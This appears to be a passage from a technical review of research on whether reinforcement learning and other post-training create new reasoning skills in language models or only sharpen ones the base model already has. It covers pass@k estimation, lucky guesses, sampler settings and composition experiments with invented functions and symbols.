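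These scores come from other language models, and a judge biased toward tidy lists will score URIAL's answers highly. Lin and colleagues checked the judges against people, who agreed with them in 87.8% of pairwise comparisons. But people can also mistake style for substance, as the study of ChatGPT imitators found. The open models, whether prompted or trained, all remained weak at mathematics and code compared with OpenAI's, so the experiment is stronger evidence about conversation than about difficult skills.

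Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, instead asked whether a base model can reproduce the answers that trained models give. They prompted base models with examples and rough hints about what the response should contain. The answers resembled those of trained models as closely as the trained models' answers resembled each other. This is a sensible standard, since two trained models will also word an answer differently. Lake and colleagues conclude that current alignment methods capture the useful, assistant-like part of what base models do but do not extend it.

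### What the prompt may have supplied

Post-training may have improved how the model chooses what to say, and the hints remove the need for that choice. Suppose a user asks how to prepare for a job interview, and the hint mentions researching the company, practising answers and planning the journey. The base model then only has to turn the list into paragraphs, without picking those points out of everything one might say about interviews. Lake and colleagues' result shows that the base model can write the answer once it has a rough outline, but it doesn't show whether the model would have found the outline without the hint.

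URIAL is less exposed to this objection. The same thousand tokens preceded all 1,000 test questions, so they cannot have contained the answers, and the facts must have come from the base model. The retrieval experiment in the table points the same way. For each test question, Lin and colleagues searched 800,000 question-and-answer pairs for the three most similar questions and put those into the prompt. The retrieved examples had far more to do with the question than a text about renewable energy, yet the base model scored lower with them than with URIAL. (URIAL also had a system prompt and carefully styled answers, so the comparison doesn't tell us which of its parts did the work.)

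The objection is much stronger for values. URIAL's system prompt describes the conduct that the safety score rewards, and safety accounts for nearly a third of the rise in Llama-2-7B's average score from 2.90 to 4.33. With Llama-2-70B, the system prompt and the single example about renewable energy raised the safety score from 1.50 to 4.88. The base model could evidently act on a description of a harmless assistant, but the values in this experiment came from the prompt. Without the description, the model mostly didn't behave that way, and it might follow a description of a ruthless assistant just as well.

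A model can also learn a skill from the prompt itself. If a prompt explains an invented notation with three worked examples and the model then uses it, the notation came from the prompt. Giving the same prompt to a much weaker base model would be a useful control, because if the weak model also succeeds, the prompt probably supplies most of the skill. The prompt's length in bits is a rough upper limit on how much information it can have contributed. A base model's failure is harder to interpret than its success, because a better prompt might have worked.

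### Estimating success over many tries

Repeated sampling avoids most of this, because the prompt can be as plain as the one used in training. The measure is pass@k. Drawing exactly k answers per problem and counting the problems solved at least once gives a noisy result, so researchers usually draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones and compute, for each problem,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

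The denominator counts all the ways to pick k answers out of n, and the numerator counts the ways to pick k wrong ones, so the fraction is the share of selections with no correct answer. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, and k = 3, there are 120 selections, of which 56 contain only wrong answers, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Treating the success rate as exactly 2 in 10 would give 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, and this method underestimates pass@k on average.

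The ranking of two models by pass@k can reverse as k grows. This happens if, for example, a base model has a 1% chance of solving any problem on each try, and a trained model has a 60% chance on 70% of the problems and no chance on the rest.

| Tries per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 42% |
| 10 | 10% | 70% |
| 120 | 70% | 70% |
| 256 | 92% | 70% |

The trained model is the better choice for getting one good answer, but the base model is better when an automatic checker can test 256 tries. The table also shows that, because of training, the model can no longer solve 30% of the problems. It doesn't show whether the trained model solves the other 70% in a new way, because pass@k counts solved problems regardless of method.

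An average first-try score is little help in predicting the rest of the curve. A base model that always solved one problem in a hundred and never solved the others would also score 1% on the first try, and it would still score 1% after 256 tries.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

The best-known use of this test is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025). For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 base models (7 to 32 billion parameters) to versions that other groups had trained by RLVR, using six benchmarks that ranged from school word problems to AIME 2024. They also tested models for programming and for mathematics with pictures, but those starting models had already learned to follow instructions or to reason. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples.

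The trained models scored higher when given one try per problem, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 tries. The curves for programming and visual problems were similar.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. As training went on, they tracked its scores on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, an easier set. All scores are percentages.

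| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 try | Omni-MATH, 256 tries | MATH500, 1 try | MATH500, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

In the first 150 training steps, the first-try score on Omni-MATH more than doubled, while the score at 256 tries barely changed. The next 300 steps raised the first-try score by 3 points but lowered the score at 256 tries by more than 4. The model seems to have first become more reliable, then narrower in the range of problems it can solve. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current RLVR can achieve, and that the base model's solutions already contain every line of reasoning the trained model uses.

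Yue and colleagues' own figures support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. They tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and with 256 tries per problem, all six trained models solved slightly more of MATH500 than the base model, by one to six problems out of 500. The base model therefore didn't overtake the trained model in every comparison, although all the models scored above 96% on this test, which leaves little room to see a difference. For the claim about lines of reasoning, they compared which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a batch of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model hadn't. They also showed that the base model assigns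 a high average probability per token to the trained model's answers, but only for two problems, and a high average can hide the few unlikely tokens that matter.

The study's most useful control is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on reasoning written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Its curve stayed clearly above the base model's over the whole range of sample counts, so the test can detect abilities the base model lacked when training adds them from an outside source.

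A smaller experiment gives a similar result. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 school-level word problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong with greedy decoding but got right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples and had a 23.5% chance on a single try, so these problems were not far beyond its ability. In a longer run, 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even under lenient scoring, which the paper describes as a modest but real gain in reasoning, in addition to a larger gain in formatting.

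### Right answers by luck

Qu's warning that large sampling budgets reward lucky guesses also applies to AIME. A program that guesses a whole number from 0 to 999 at random has a one in a thousand chance of being right each time. Its chance of being right at least once in k guesses is 1 − 0.999ᵏ, or about 23% for 256 guesses, 64% for 1,024 and 99.97% for 8,192.

A model that can solve part of a problem can do much better than a random program. If it can narrow the answer to 100 candidates, it has a 1% chance of being right on each guess and a 92% chance of being right at least once in 256 tries. The imaginary base model above has the same figures, so nobody could tell from its pass@k curve whether it sometimes reasons correctly or always guesses among 100 numbers.

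Yue and colleagues addressed this problem in two ways. They asked the 7-billion-parameter base model to answer AIME 2024 problems without any reasoning, and removed those it answered correctly at least once but less than 5% of the time. The curves kept their shape on the 18 problems that remained. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had answered correctly. Among word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On the filtered AIME set, the base model had a valid solution for five of its seven hard problems, with one other case unclear, and the trained model for four of its six. These checks show that the base model doesn't merely guess, but there are too few AIME problems to determine how much of a whole curve is due to luck.

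In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) count a sample as a success only if both its answer and its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, are correct. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, uses the estimator above, with c now the number of these successes. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model checked each solution several times.

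They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the DAPO model trained from it. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the DAPO model stayed ahead by the new measure on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was wider on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training and so cannot have been in its data. The difference was small on MATH500 and another fairly easy set, and RLVR brought no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics questions.

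In the preprint of the same title, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) include examples of the base model reaching correct answers through faulty reasoning. One problem asks about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The base model states that the rhombus is a square, which doesn't follow, and places the intersection of the diagonals on the hyperbola, although the problem puts it at the origin. It still arrives at the correct answer, 480.

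The judge can also make mistakes. Its instructions list missing steps and incomplete justification as faults, so it may reject a terse but valid solution, which could lower the base model's score. It may also accept a flawed solution. A single such mistake counts as a success, and one becomes likely among a thousand samples. This raises the score of whichever model guesses more, so it would shrink the gap that Wen and colleagues found. They inspected doubtful cases by hand and agreed with the judge's rejections. Their results make it likely that luck accounts for a good part of how the base model catches up on AIME, but they don't show how often it would reason its way to the answer with more tries.

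Programming problems don't need such a judge, because a program that passes a full set of tests is rarely a lucky guess. Wen and colleagues compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with the distilled model it was trained from using reinforcement learning. The trained model kept a lead on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition programming problems, up to 1,024 tries. This contradicts Yue and colleagues' curves for other programming models. Luck cannot explain the difference, and the training recipe and the difficulty of the problems are more likely causes. Wen and colleagues also found that, given many tries, a second trained model outperformed its starting model only on the medium and hard problems.

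### How rewarding answers can improve reasoning

Wen and colleagues use a short calculation about GRPO to explain how RLVR could improve reasoning even though the reward depends only on the final answer. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to one problem. Each answer gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

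Suppose 20% of the model's solutions contain correct reasoning. Correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, and flawed reasoning does so 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, with a standard deviation of about 0.44. Solutions with correct reasoning have an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.26)/0.44, or about +1.5, and flawed ones have (0.1 − 0.26)/0.44, or about −0.4. Training therefore makes correct reasoning more common, even though the reward depends only on the final answer.

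This works only while correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. It also stops working once every answer in the group is right, because all the advantages are then zero. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model learned to answer most of the training problems correctly almost every time, but for a typical one of these problems, the judge still found flaws in about 30% of the correct answers.

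The calculation describes reweighting, since it assumes that the model already writes some correct solutions. Wen and colleagues argue that the result is more than reweighting. When they trained the base model by SFT on DAPO's solutions, it nearly matched DAPO's first-try score, and solutions from earlier in DAPO's training were less effective. They infer that such solutions "cannot be directly sampled from base LLMs". The experiment doesn't establish this. It shows that training on DAPO's solutions improves the base model more than training on an ordinary batch of its own, but a much larger batch might contain some that are just as good.

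### Longer training

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that most RLVR runs stop too early. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) cites ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) as the evidence for the optimistic side, because it improved results on puzzles that the starting model handled badly. NVIDIA's report on this kind of training, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), describes a run of about 16,000 GPU hours on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using about 136,000 problems from mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. A penalty kept the model close to a reference model, but the researchers periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model in training, so the model could move much further from its starting point than a fixed reference would have allowed. First-try scores rose on average by 14.7% in mathematics and by 54.8% on logic puzzles.

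A model's first-try accuracy can rise because it solves questions it couldn't solve before or because it solves the same ones more reliably, so Wu and colleagues' comparison over many tries is more useful here. They gave the ProRL models and their starting model up to 16,384 tries per question, depending on the benchmark, and recorded which questions each model ever solved. Across about 3,400 questions, the later ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve.

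Some of this turnover is chance. If a model's success rate on a question is one in n, then n tries will include at least one success about 63% of the time, so even two runs of the same model would disagree on many borderline questions. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so a surplus of 127 losses suggests a real narrowing of what the model can solve. A gain on a single question is weaker evidence unless the model solves that question often.

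Results varied by task. On three kinds of puzzle, an earlier ProRL model stayed ahead of the starting model up to the largest number of tries. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% of the questions on the first try and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 tries the starting model solved 40% and ProRL 30%. Wu and colleagues also report that, with 8,192 tries, the starting model reached 93.3% on AIME 2024 and ProRL 83.3%. That comparison is very weak evidence, because random guessing would solve practically every problem in that many tries. ProRL's lower score may only mean that its wrong answers were less varied.

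### A curriculum with a teacher

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the case where a model fails a problem in every try of a group. All the rewards are then 0, so all the advantages are also 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Each round of their method has three steps.

1. The model tries every training problem up to 256 times, and the number of tries before the first success sets the problem's difficulty.
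2. The researchers pick 10 problems that the model solves only after more than 32 tries and 10 that it doesn't solve in 256. A teacher writes structured solutions, and the model learns from them by SFT.
3. The model continues with ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of a suitable difficulty.

After three rounds, the average pass@256 of five models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 had risen by 9.8 points. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the starting models failed to solve 538 problems in 256 tries, and the new training solved 226 of them. Since 350 problems remained unsolved, the trained models must have failed on 38 that their starting models had solved. Gains outnumbered losses by about six to one, whereas Wu and colleagues found more losses than gains for ProRL.

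The teacher makes this a different kind of result, because its solutions, though only about twenty per round, can contain methods that the model would never have tried. The comparison with ordinary RLVR doesn't separate the effect of these solutions from that of the curriculum. In Li and Liu's terms, the study may well show capability creation, with the new information coming from the demonstrations rather than from the reward.

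The starting scores may also be inaccurate. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the model that Wen and colleagues trusted to judge competition mathematics, solved only 15.2% of MATH500 at the first try in this study, while an older and simpler Qwen model solved 49.8%. A limit on answer length or a strict answer format could explain the low score, in which case some problems counted as unsolved may have been solved but not recognised. Correct guesses may also have been counted as solutions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the lowest first-try score on MATH500, 9.2%, but the highest starting score of the five models on AIME 2024 at 256 tries, 53.3%.

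Ordinary RLVR sometimes moved the boundary. It raised Qwen3-8B from 12.2% to 36.7% on AIME 2025 at 256 tries, and it lowered Llama from 73.6% to 55.4% on MATH500. The average change was only −0.5 because large gains and losses offset each other.

### Lost variety and the settings of the sampler

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike, which can hide something it has learned. Suppose a base model solves 80 of 100 problems within 256 tries each, some of them only once or twice. Training teaches it to solve 8 of the remaining 20, but it now nearly always takes the same approach, so it no longer solves 12 problems that it used to solve by trying something unusual. Its score falls from 80 to 76 despite the 8 newly solved problems. Wu and colleagues compare the models question by question, which reveals such gains. In one of their comparisons, each model solved 12 questions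 on a benchmark, but only 10 of those questions were the same.

Yue and colleagues tested whether the trained model's less varied output explains their curves. They raised its temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, until its output was as varied as the base model's. Its scores at large k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so less varied sampling doesn't fully explain the narrowing.

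For open-ended questions, a trained model's responses may vary less without losing useful information. Lake and colleagues found that trained models give longer answers that combine what a base model would spread over several responses, and found little evidence that useful information had been lost. This does not apply to pass@k on mathematics problems, because each problem has one answer and a model cannot cover several approaches by listing them.

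The temperature also affects what the base model appears able to do. Suppose a solution depends on three choices between two tokens, and the base model gives the right token a 10% probability each time. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, the model makes all three right choices once in a thousand tries, so 256 tries have a 23% chance of including the solution. At 0.6, the temperature in Yue and colleagues' main experiments, the right token's probability drops to 2.5%. The model then makes all three right choices once in about 64,000 tries, and the chance of getting the solution in 256 tries falls to 0.4%.

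Their sampler also kept only the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. In the example, the wrong token now has 97.5%, so the sampler discards the right one, and more tries will never produce the solution. The base model's parameters are the same in all three cases.

A higher temperature isn't always fairer, because it also makes errors more likely at all the other tokens. Yue and colleagues found that the base model's scores fell above a temperature of 1, as its text became less coherent, while the trained model's scores stayed fairly stable. They chose 0.6 because both models did well at that temperature. They also left worked examples out of the prompts. Such examples often help base models, so their curves may understate what a well-prompted base model can do. Before claiming that a base model cannot solve a problem, a researcher should try several temperatures,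 remove the cut-off and use a good prompt.

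## Testing skills known to be absent before training

Sampling a base model can show that a skill is rare but can't prove that it is absent, and most developers don't publish the training data that might settle the question. Researchers can avoid both problems by using a task that relies on functions or facts invented after the base model's training ended. The model can then learn them only during the experiment, and the researchers know what data they trained it on at each stage. A typical experiment teaches a model the parts of a task and then tests whether it can combine them in ways that no stage of training included.

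### A worked example with two invented functions

Suppose a researcher makes up two functions on strings of letters and gives them meaningless names. Function f writes a string backwards, and function g puts a "q" after every vowel. For the string "tamo", the correct answers are:

| Expression | Answer |
|---|---|
| f("tamo") | omat |
| g("tamo") | taqmoq |
| f(g("tamo")) | qomqat |
| g(f("tamo")) | oqmaqt |

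The last two answers differ, so a model has to apply the functions in the right order. The experiment then has four stages.

1. SFT teaches the model f, g and about twenty other functions, one at a time, on many strings. The prompts explain the functions during this stage only.
2. The researcher checks that the model applies each function correctly to new strings, and then samples many answers to f(g(x)) to find the starting point.
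3. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for correct final strings on some pairs of functions, but f(g(x)) is not among them.
4. The researcher tests f(g(x)), other untrained pairs, and chains of three or more functions.

If the third stage had included f(g(x)) with other strings, the model would only need to apply a familiar combination to a new input to solve f(g("tamo")). If it had included only other pairs of functions, the model must have some general ability to combine functions. Long chains make memorisation even less plausible, because 24 functions form 576 ordered pairs but about 110 billion chains of eight. A random guess is also very unlikely to be correct, since there are about 309 million strings of six letters.

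To tell whether training taught a model to combine functions, we need to know how well it combined them before. Suppose the model applies f correctly 90% of the time, and g equally often. If it can apply one after the other, it should solve f(g(x)) about 81% of the time before any reinforcement learning. A score near 81% means that it could already combine functions, whereas a score near zero means that it lacked something besides the two functions.

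Inventing new functions cannot remove a base model's earlier exposure to composition, which means feeding one function's result into the next. Nested expressions such as f(g(x)) are common in mathematics textbooks and computer programs, and any recent base model has seen millions of them. These experiments therefore control for prior knowledge of the individual functions much better than for prior knowledge of composition.

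### Evidence that reinforcement learning can teach composition

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used string functions in this way. They found that after a model had learned the functions separately, it could learn through reinforcement learning to solve combinations it had not seen, including longer chains than those in its training. Their published data sets include 118,000 examples for teaching the functions, 500,000 reinforcement learning problems with single functions, another 500,000 with pairs, and about 2,050 test problems with eight nested functions.

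The ability also transferred to a second task. The model improved at combinations in that task without reinforcement learning on them, provided it had already learned the task's parts. Next-token training on the same data produced neither result. The transfer is strong evidence against memorisation, because the two tasks share no functions. When Yuan and colleagues gave the models more tries per problem, the gap between them sometimes shrank on easy problems but grew on hard ones, so an average over a mixed benchmark can obscure a real gain.

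But reinforcement learning can only reward what the model writes, so the model must have solved some pairs before training could teach it anything about them. The training may have reinforced a habit the model already followed now and then, such as working out the inner function first and writing down the result. The long chains are therefore the main evidence for a new capability, because the model is much less likely to have solved them occasionally at the start.

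Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, ran a similar test with invented facts. They wrote biographies of fictional people and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer questions using facts it had memorised and facts in the prompt. The combined task needs both. For example, to name the occupation of the business partner of a newspaper's new chief editor, the model might have to read the editor's name in the prompt and then recall who the partner is. Some test questions used familiar chains of relations with new people, some used new chains of familiar relations, and some included a relation that no training question had used.

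SFT alone gave these scores on the combined task, in per cent:

| SFT on | Familiar chains | New chains | Chains with a new relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| the two kinds of question separately | 35.2 | 28.2 | 24.1 |
| combined questions | 90.3 | 76.3 | 18.4 |

The model trained on combined questions did very well until the test included an unfamiliar relation, when its score fell to 18.4, below that of the model that had never practised the combined task. (An appendix gives 7.8 rather than 18.4, which would make the fall steeper.) Cheng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions. The model that had learned the two parts nearly doubled its scores at all three levels. Models that had learned from 10% or 20% of the combined questions in supervised fine-tuning (roughly 18,000 or 36,000 examples) started with similar scores but gained almost nothing, and models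 that had learned only one of the two parts also did poorly.

Cheng and colleagues also gave the models up to 512 tries per question. The lead from reinforcement learning lasted through 512 tries for the model that had learned the parts separately, but was gone by 32 for the model that had practised combined questions in SFT. They conclude that reinforcement learning creates a new skill in the first case and amplifies an existing one in the second.

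The second half of that conclusion fits the results better than the first. Before reinforcement learning, the model with only the component skills answered between a quarter and a third of the combined questions on its first try, so it could already combine the two sources to some extent. Training on as few as 50 combined examples also clearly improved it, whether through reinforcement learning or either of two kinds of fine-tuning. Since so little training was needed, the model could probably almost do this already. The persistent gap does show that ordinary sampling would not have produced many of the answers, so the training counts as capability creation in Li and Liu's sense for a budget of 512 tries.

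Among questions that the model got wrong both before and after reinforcement learning, the first mistake came 18.5% of the way through the chain before training and 71.8% of the way through afterwards. Before training, 86% of mistakes involved a fact in the prompt, whereas afterwards 70% involved a memorised fact. These changes suggest that the model had become much better at looking things up in the prompt at the right moment, and now failed mainly because it could not recall something.

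### A case where it taught none

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Select and Improve*, using arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, where results wrap round to 0 after 10. Each prompt replaces the numbers with random symbols. "Evaluation" problems give a starting number and a list of operations, and ask for the result. "Inversion" problems give the result instead and ask for the starting number. A solver can work forwards or backwards on either kind, but forwards is easier for evaluation and backwards is easier for inversion.

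Three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned through SFT to solve problems of two to five steps, one using forward reasoning, one backward reasoning and one a mixture. They then underwent reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps. The table shows the percentage of these longer problems solved on the first try.

| Reasoning in the SFT data | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
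| backward only | 24.5 | 50.8 |
| forward only | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| both | 47.0 | 95.7 |

The model that could already use both methods learned which one suits each kind of problem. The models that could use only one method got better at it where they still had room to improve, but they never learned the other. On inversion problems, the forward-only model scored 10.7% before reinforcement learning and 11.0% after, close to the 9% expected from guessing randomly among eleven possible answers.

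To test composition, Krishnamurthy and colleagues used chains of such problems, in which the answer to one becomes a number in the next. They first trained one model on single problems only, and another on single problems and chains of two. They then trained both with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five. The model that had seen chains of two improved a great deal, but the other did not improve at all, although it could solve the separate problems. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning can extend composition to harder cases but does not teach it from scratch, and they acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

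### What could explain the conflict

Two other studies varied what the models practised. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 24 of Yuan and colleagues' string functions and tested models on chains of four functions that the models had not been trained on. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used operations on data structures, such as inserting a number into a list or a search tree. They trained models on single operations or on sequences, with inputs of 5 to 10 items, and tested them on inputs of up to 30 items.

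| Study | Preparation | Reinforcement learning on | Result on harder or untrained combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | single functions | pairs of functions | improves, also on longer chains |
| Cheng and colleagues | two kinds of question, separately | combined questions | scores nearly double |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | single problems | chains of 3–5 problems | no gain |
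| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | single problems and chains of 2 | chains of 3–5 problems | large gain |
| Kong and colleagues | chains of 3 functions | single functions | 4.8% to 14.8% |
| Kong and colleagues | chains of 3 functions | chains of 3 functions | 4.8% to 42.6% |
| He and colleagues | none beyond the original model | single operations | little or no gain |
| He and colleagues | none beyond the original model | sequences of operations | large gain |

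Practising skills separately helps much less than practising them in combination. *OMEGA* (2025) found the same in mathematics, where models often scored above 69% on each of two skills after reinforcement learning but mostly failed on problems that needed both. Kong and colleagues also removed eight functions from the reinforcement learning data and then put them back in different forms. Practice with those functions alone did little to improve performance on longer chains, but practice with chains that contained them recovered most of the lost performance.

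This cannot be the whole explanation, because Krishnamurthy and colleagues' failed run did practise combinations. But it started with chains of at least three problems, while Yuan and colleagues' training data included pairs. Suppose a model passes an answer correctly from one problem to the next only 5% of the time. Ignoring other mistakes, it solves 1 in 20 chains of two problems, but only about 6 in a million chains of five, which have four such links. Reinforcement learning would soon find a success to reward on chains of two, but not on chains of five. A few chains of two in the SFT data would then matter because they make the first successes likely. In Kong and colleagues' theory, too, reinforcement learning can strengthen a useful step only if the model already takes it sometimes.

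Lucky guesses may have made matters worse. In arithmetic with eleven possible answers, a group of eight random guesses contains at least one correct answer 53% of the time. Reinforcement learning would then reward whatever reasoning preceded the lucky guess, and this noise could outweigh the reward for the rare correct reasoning. This rarely happens with string functions, because a wrong method almost never produces the right string.

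The runs also differed in size. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used 1,024 problems, updated only a small add-on to the model, and penalised drift from the starting model. Cheng and colleagues used more than twelve times as many problems. Their "parts" were also less basic than the word suggests, because each kind of question already involved chains of two to five facts, and the model only had to learn to switch between sources.

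Of these differences, the initial success rate seems the most likely cause. A direct test would repeat Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment with no chains in SFT, reinforcement learning on chains of two, and more possible answers. If the model still learned nothing, their conclusion would be much stronger. Until then, the result shows only that the model did not learn composition in this training run, which leaves open whether reinforcement learning can teach it.

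### Longer chains and new structures

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) object in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that studies such as Yuan and colleagues' treat composition as chaining. A model that solves f(g(h(x))) after practising f(g(x)) may just be applying a familiar procedure one more time. They therefore use the number game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, to separate longer problems from problems that need a new structure. For example, a player can make 16 from 4, 3, 2 and 2 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4.

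Reinforcement learning on puzzles with three or four numbers helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model solve longer ones. With 32 tries per puzzle, the model solved 68% of those with five numbers and 41% of those with six. To test new structures, Park and colleagues removed from the training data every puzzle built on the form A/B + C or its four-number extensions. The model still learned to use these forms, starting with the simplest.

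The base model could already write all these expressions, but it very rarely wrote one for a puzzle that needed it, even with 512 times the sampling budget used in training. Park and colleagues infer that the missing skill was choosing when to use the form. A simple label of "present" or "absent" would miss this difference between being able to write the form and using it correctly on a given puzzle.

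The form may not have been entirely absent from training. A player can make 6 from 12, 3 and 2 as 12 − 3 × 2 or as 12/3 + 2. A puzzle that the researchers built on the first form would also reward the second, so the test is sound only if they also excluded puzzles with such alternative solutions.

Structure also affected difficulty when the number of steps stayed the same. In puzzles with four numbers where the last operation is a division, the small model was right 88% of the times it divided one pair by another, but only 61% of the times it divided a single number by an expression of three. In the second case, the model has to write the division sign before it has worked out the divisor. A training run that fails on one kind of combination may therefore succeed on another with the same parts.

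### When better steps make a long solution possible

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that reinforcement learning can create a capability without teaching composition. As in Li and Liu's ten-step task, the chances of getting each step right multiply if the steps are independent. With five steps at 0.3 each, the chance of a complete solution is 0.0024. If training raises each step to 0.7, that chance rises to 0.168, about 69 times as high.

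Wang and colleagues tested this on four invented systems of symbols. In one, a state consists of three letters, and combining two states adds the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and wrapping around after Z, so that A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with reinforcement learning on single operations only, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. They selected the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training. After training, 22.6% of these had a success rate of at least one in eight, and those problems averaged about 60%. The product of the step accuracies also predicted the scores on whole problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

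Wang and colleagues count these problems as new capabilities because they assume that a model lacks a capability if it fails despite exhaustive sampling. But 128 tries are not exhaustive by the standard of their own example. A model with a success rate of 0.0024 has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 tries and a 92% chance in 1,024. The model may therefore have been able to solve many of the "impossible" problems with more tries. A model could also go from failing all 128 tries to a 60% success rate without learning a new method. On a five-step problem, a 60% success rate requires only about 90% accuracy per step, and a model that gets nearly half of its steps right could still fail all 128 tries.

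Part of the gain could also come from formatting. The models' average reward on single operations started near zero and rose sharply within 100 training steps, and the scoring accepted only an exact answer in a box. A model that solves a problem but always omits the box fails no matter how many tries it gets. Scoring the base models' answers more leniently would show how much this matters.

By Li and Liu's definition, the result is capability creation for someone with 128 tries, but elicitation for someone who can check each step and retry the failed ones, and probably also for someone with several thousand tries. In everyday terms, the model has become reliable at a skill it already had, which makes long tasks possible. Similarly, a person who misadds one column in three can't do a company's accounts, but could do them by adding more reliably, without learning anything new about accounting.

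This argument seems to contradict He and colleagues, whose models gained little from practice on single operations. Their theory explains when each result should hold. Let ε be a model's error rate on single steps and T the number of steps in a problem. They prove that

$$\Pr[\text{failure}]\le C\,\varepsilon$$

where C measures how much more often the situations in a long problem occur there than in the single-step training data. C is at least T if the model can reach every step without an earlier mistake. With an error rate of 1% and 30 steps, the bound is therefore 30% at best. If long problems lead to situations that single-step practice rarely includes, C becomes so large that the bound promises nothing.

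Wang and colleagues' problems had at most five operations of one kind, and their models had a lot of room to improve on the single steps. The hardest tasks in the study by He and colleagues required a model to merge the results of several branches. All the models in that study were close to perfect on the single steps, yet the one trained only on those steps soon fell to nearly zero on whole tasks as the inputs grew. The model trained on whole tasks must therefore have gained something other than better single steps, such as keeping track of intermediate results. Comparing a model's score on whole problems with the product of its scores on the single steps is a useful check on any claim that it learned to combine steps.

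### Models that have read only old text

An invented function still relies on ideas that a model learns in modern pretraining. Researchers can exclude those ideas too by training a model from scratch on text written before the ideas existed. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation.

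They gave several such pairs of models HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, with a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples and 100 tries per problem. The models trained on old text solved some problems, and their scores rose slowly with scale but stayed far below those of their modern counterparts. All their correct programs were either single lines, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by copying the function and changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

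Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That may be right, since a model can learn about addition, subtraction and ciphers from text of the 1920s. But a model that copies the example with small random changes might also produce the minus sign once in 100 tries. Counting how often the model made other one-character changes would help tell these explanations apart. Either way, the model picked up only a little programming from examples, and the prompt supplied most of the code.

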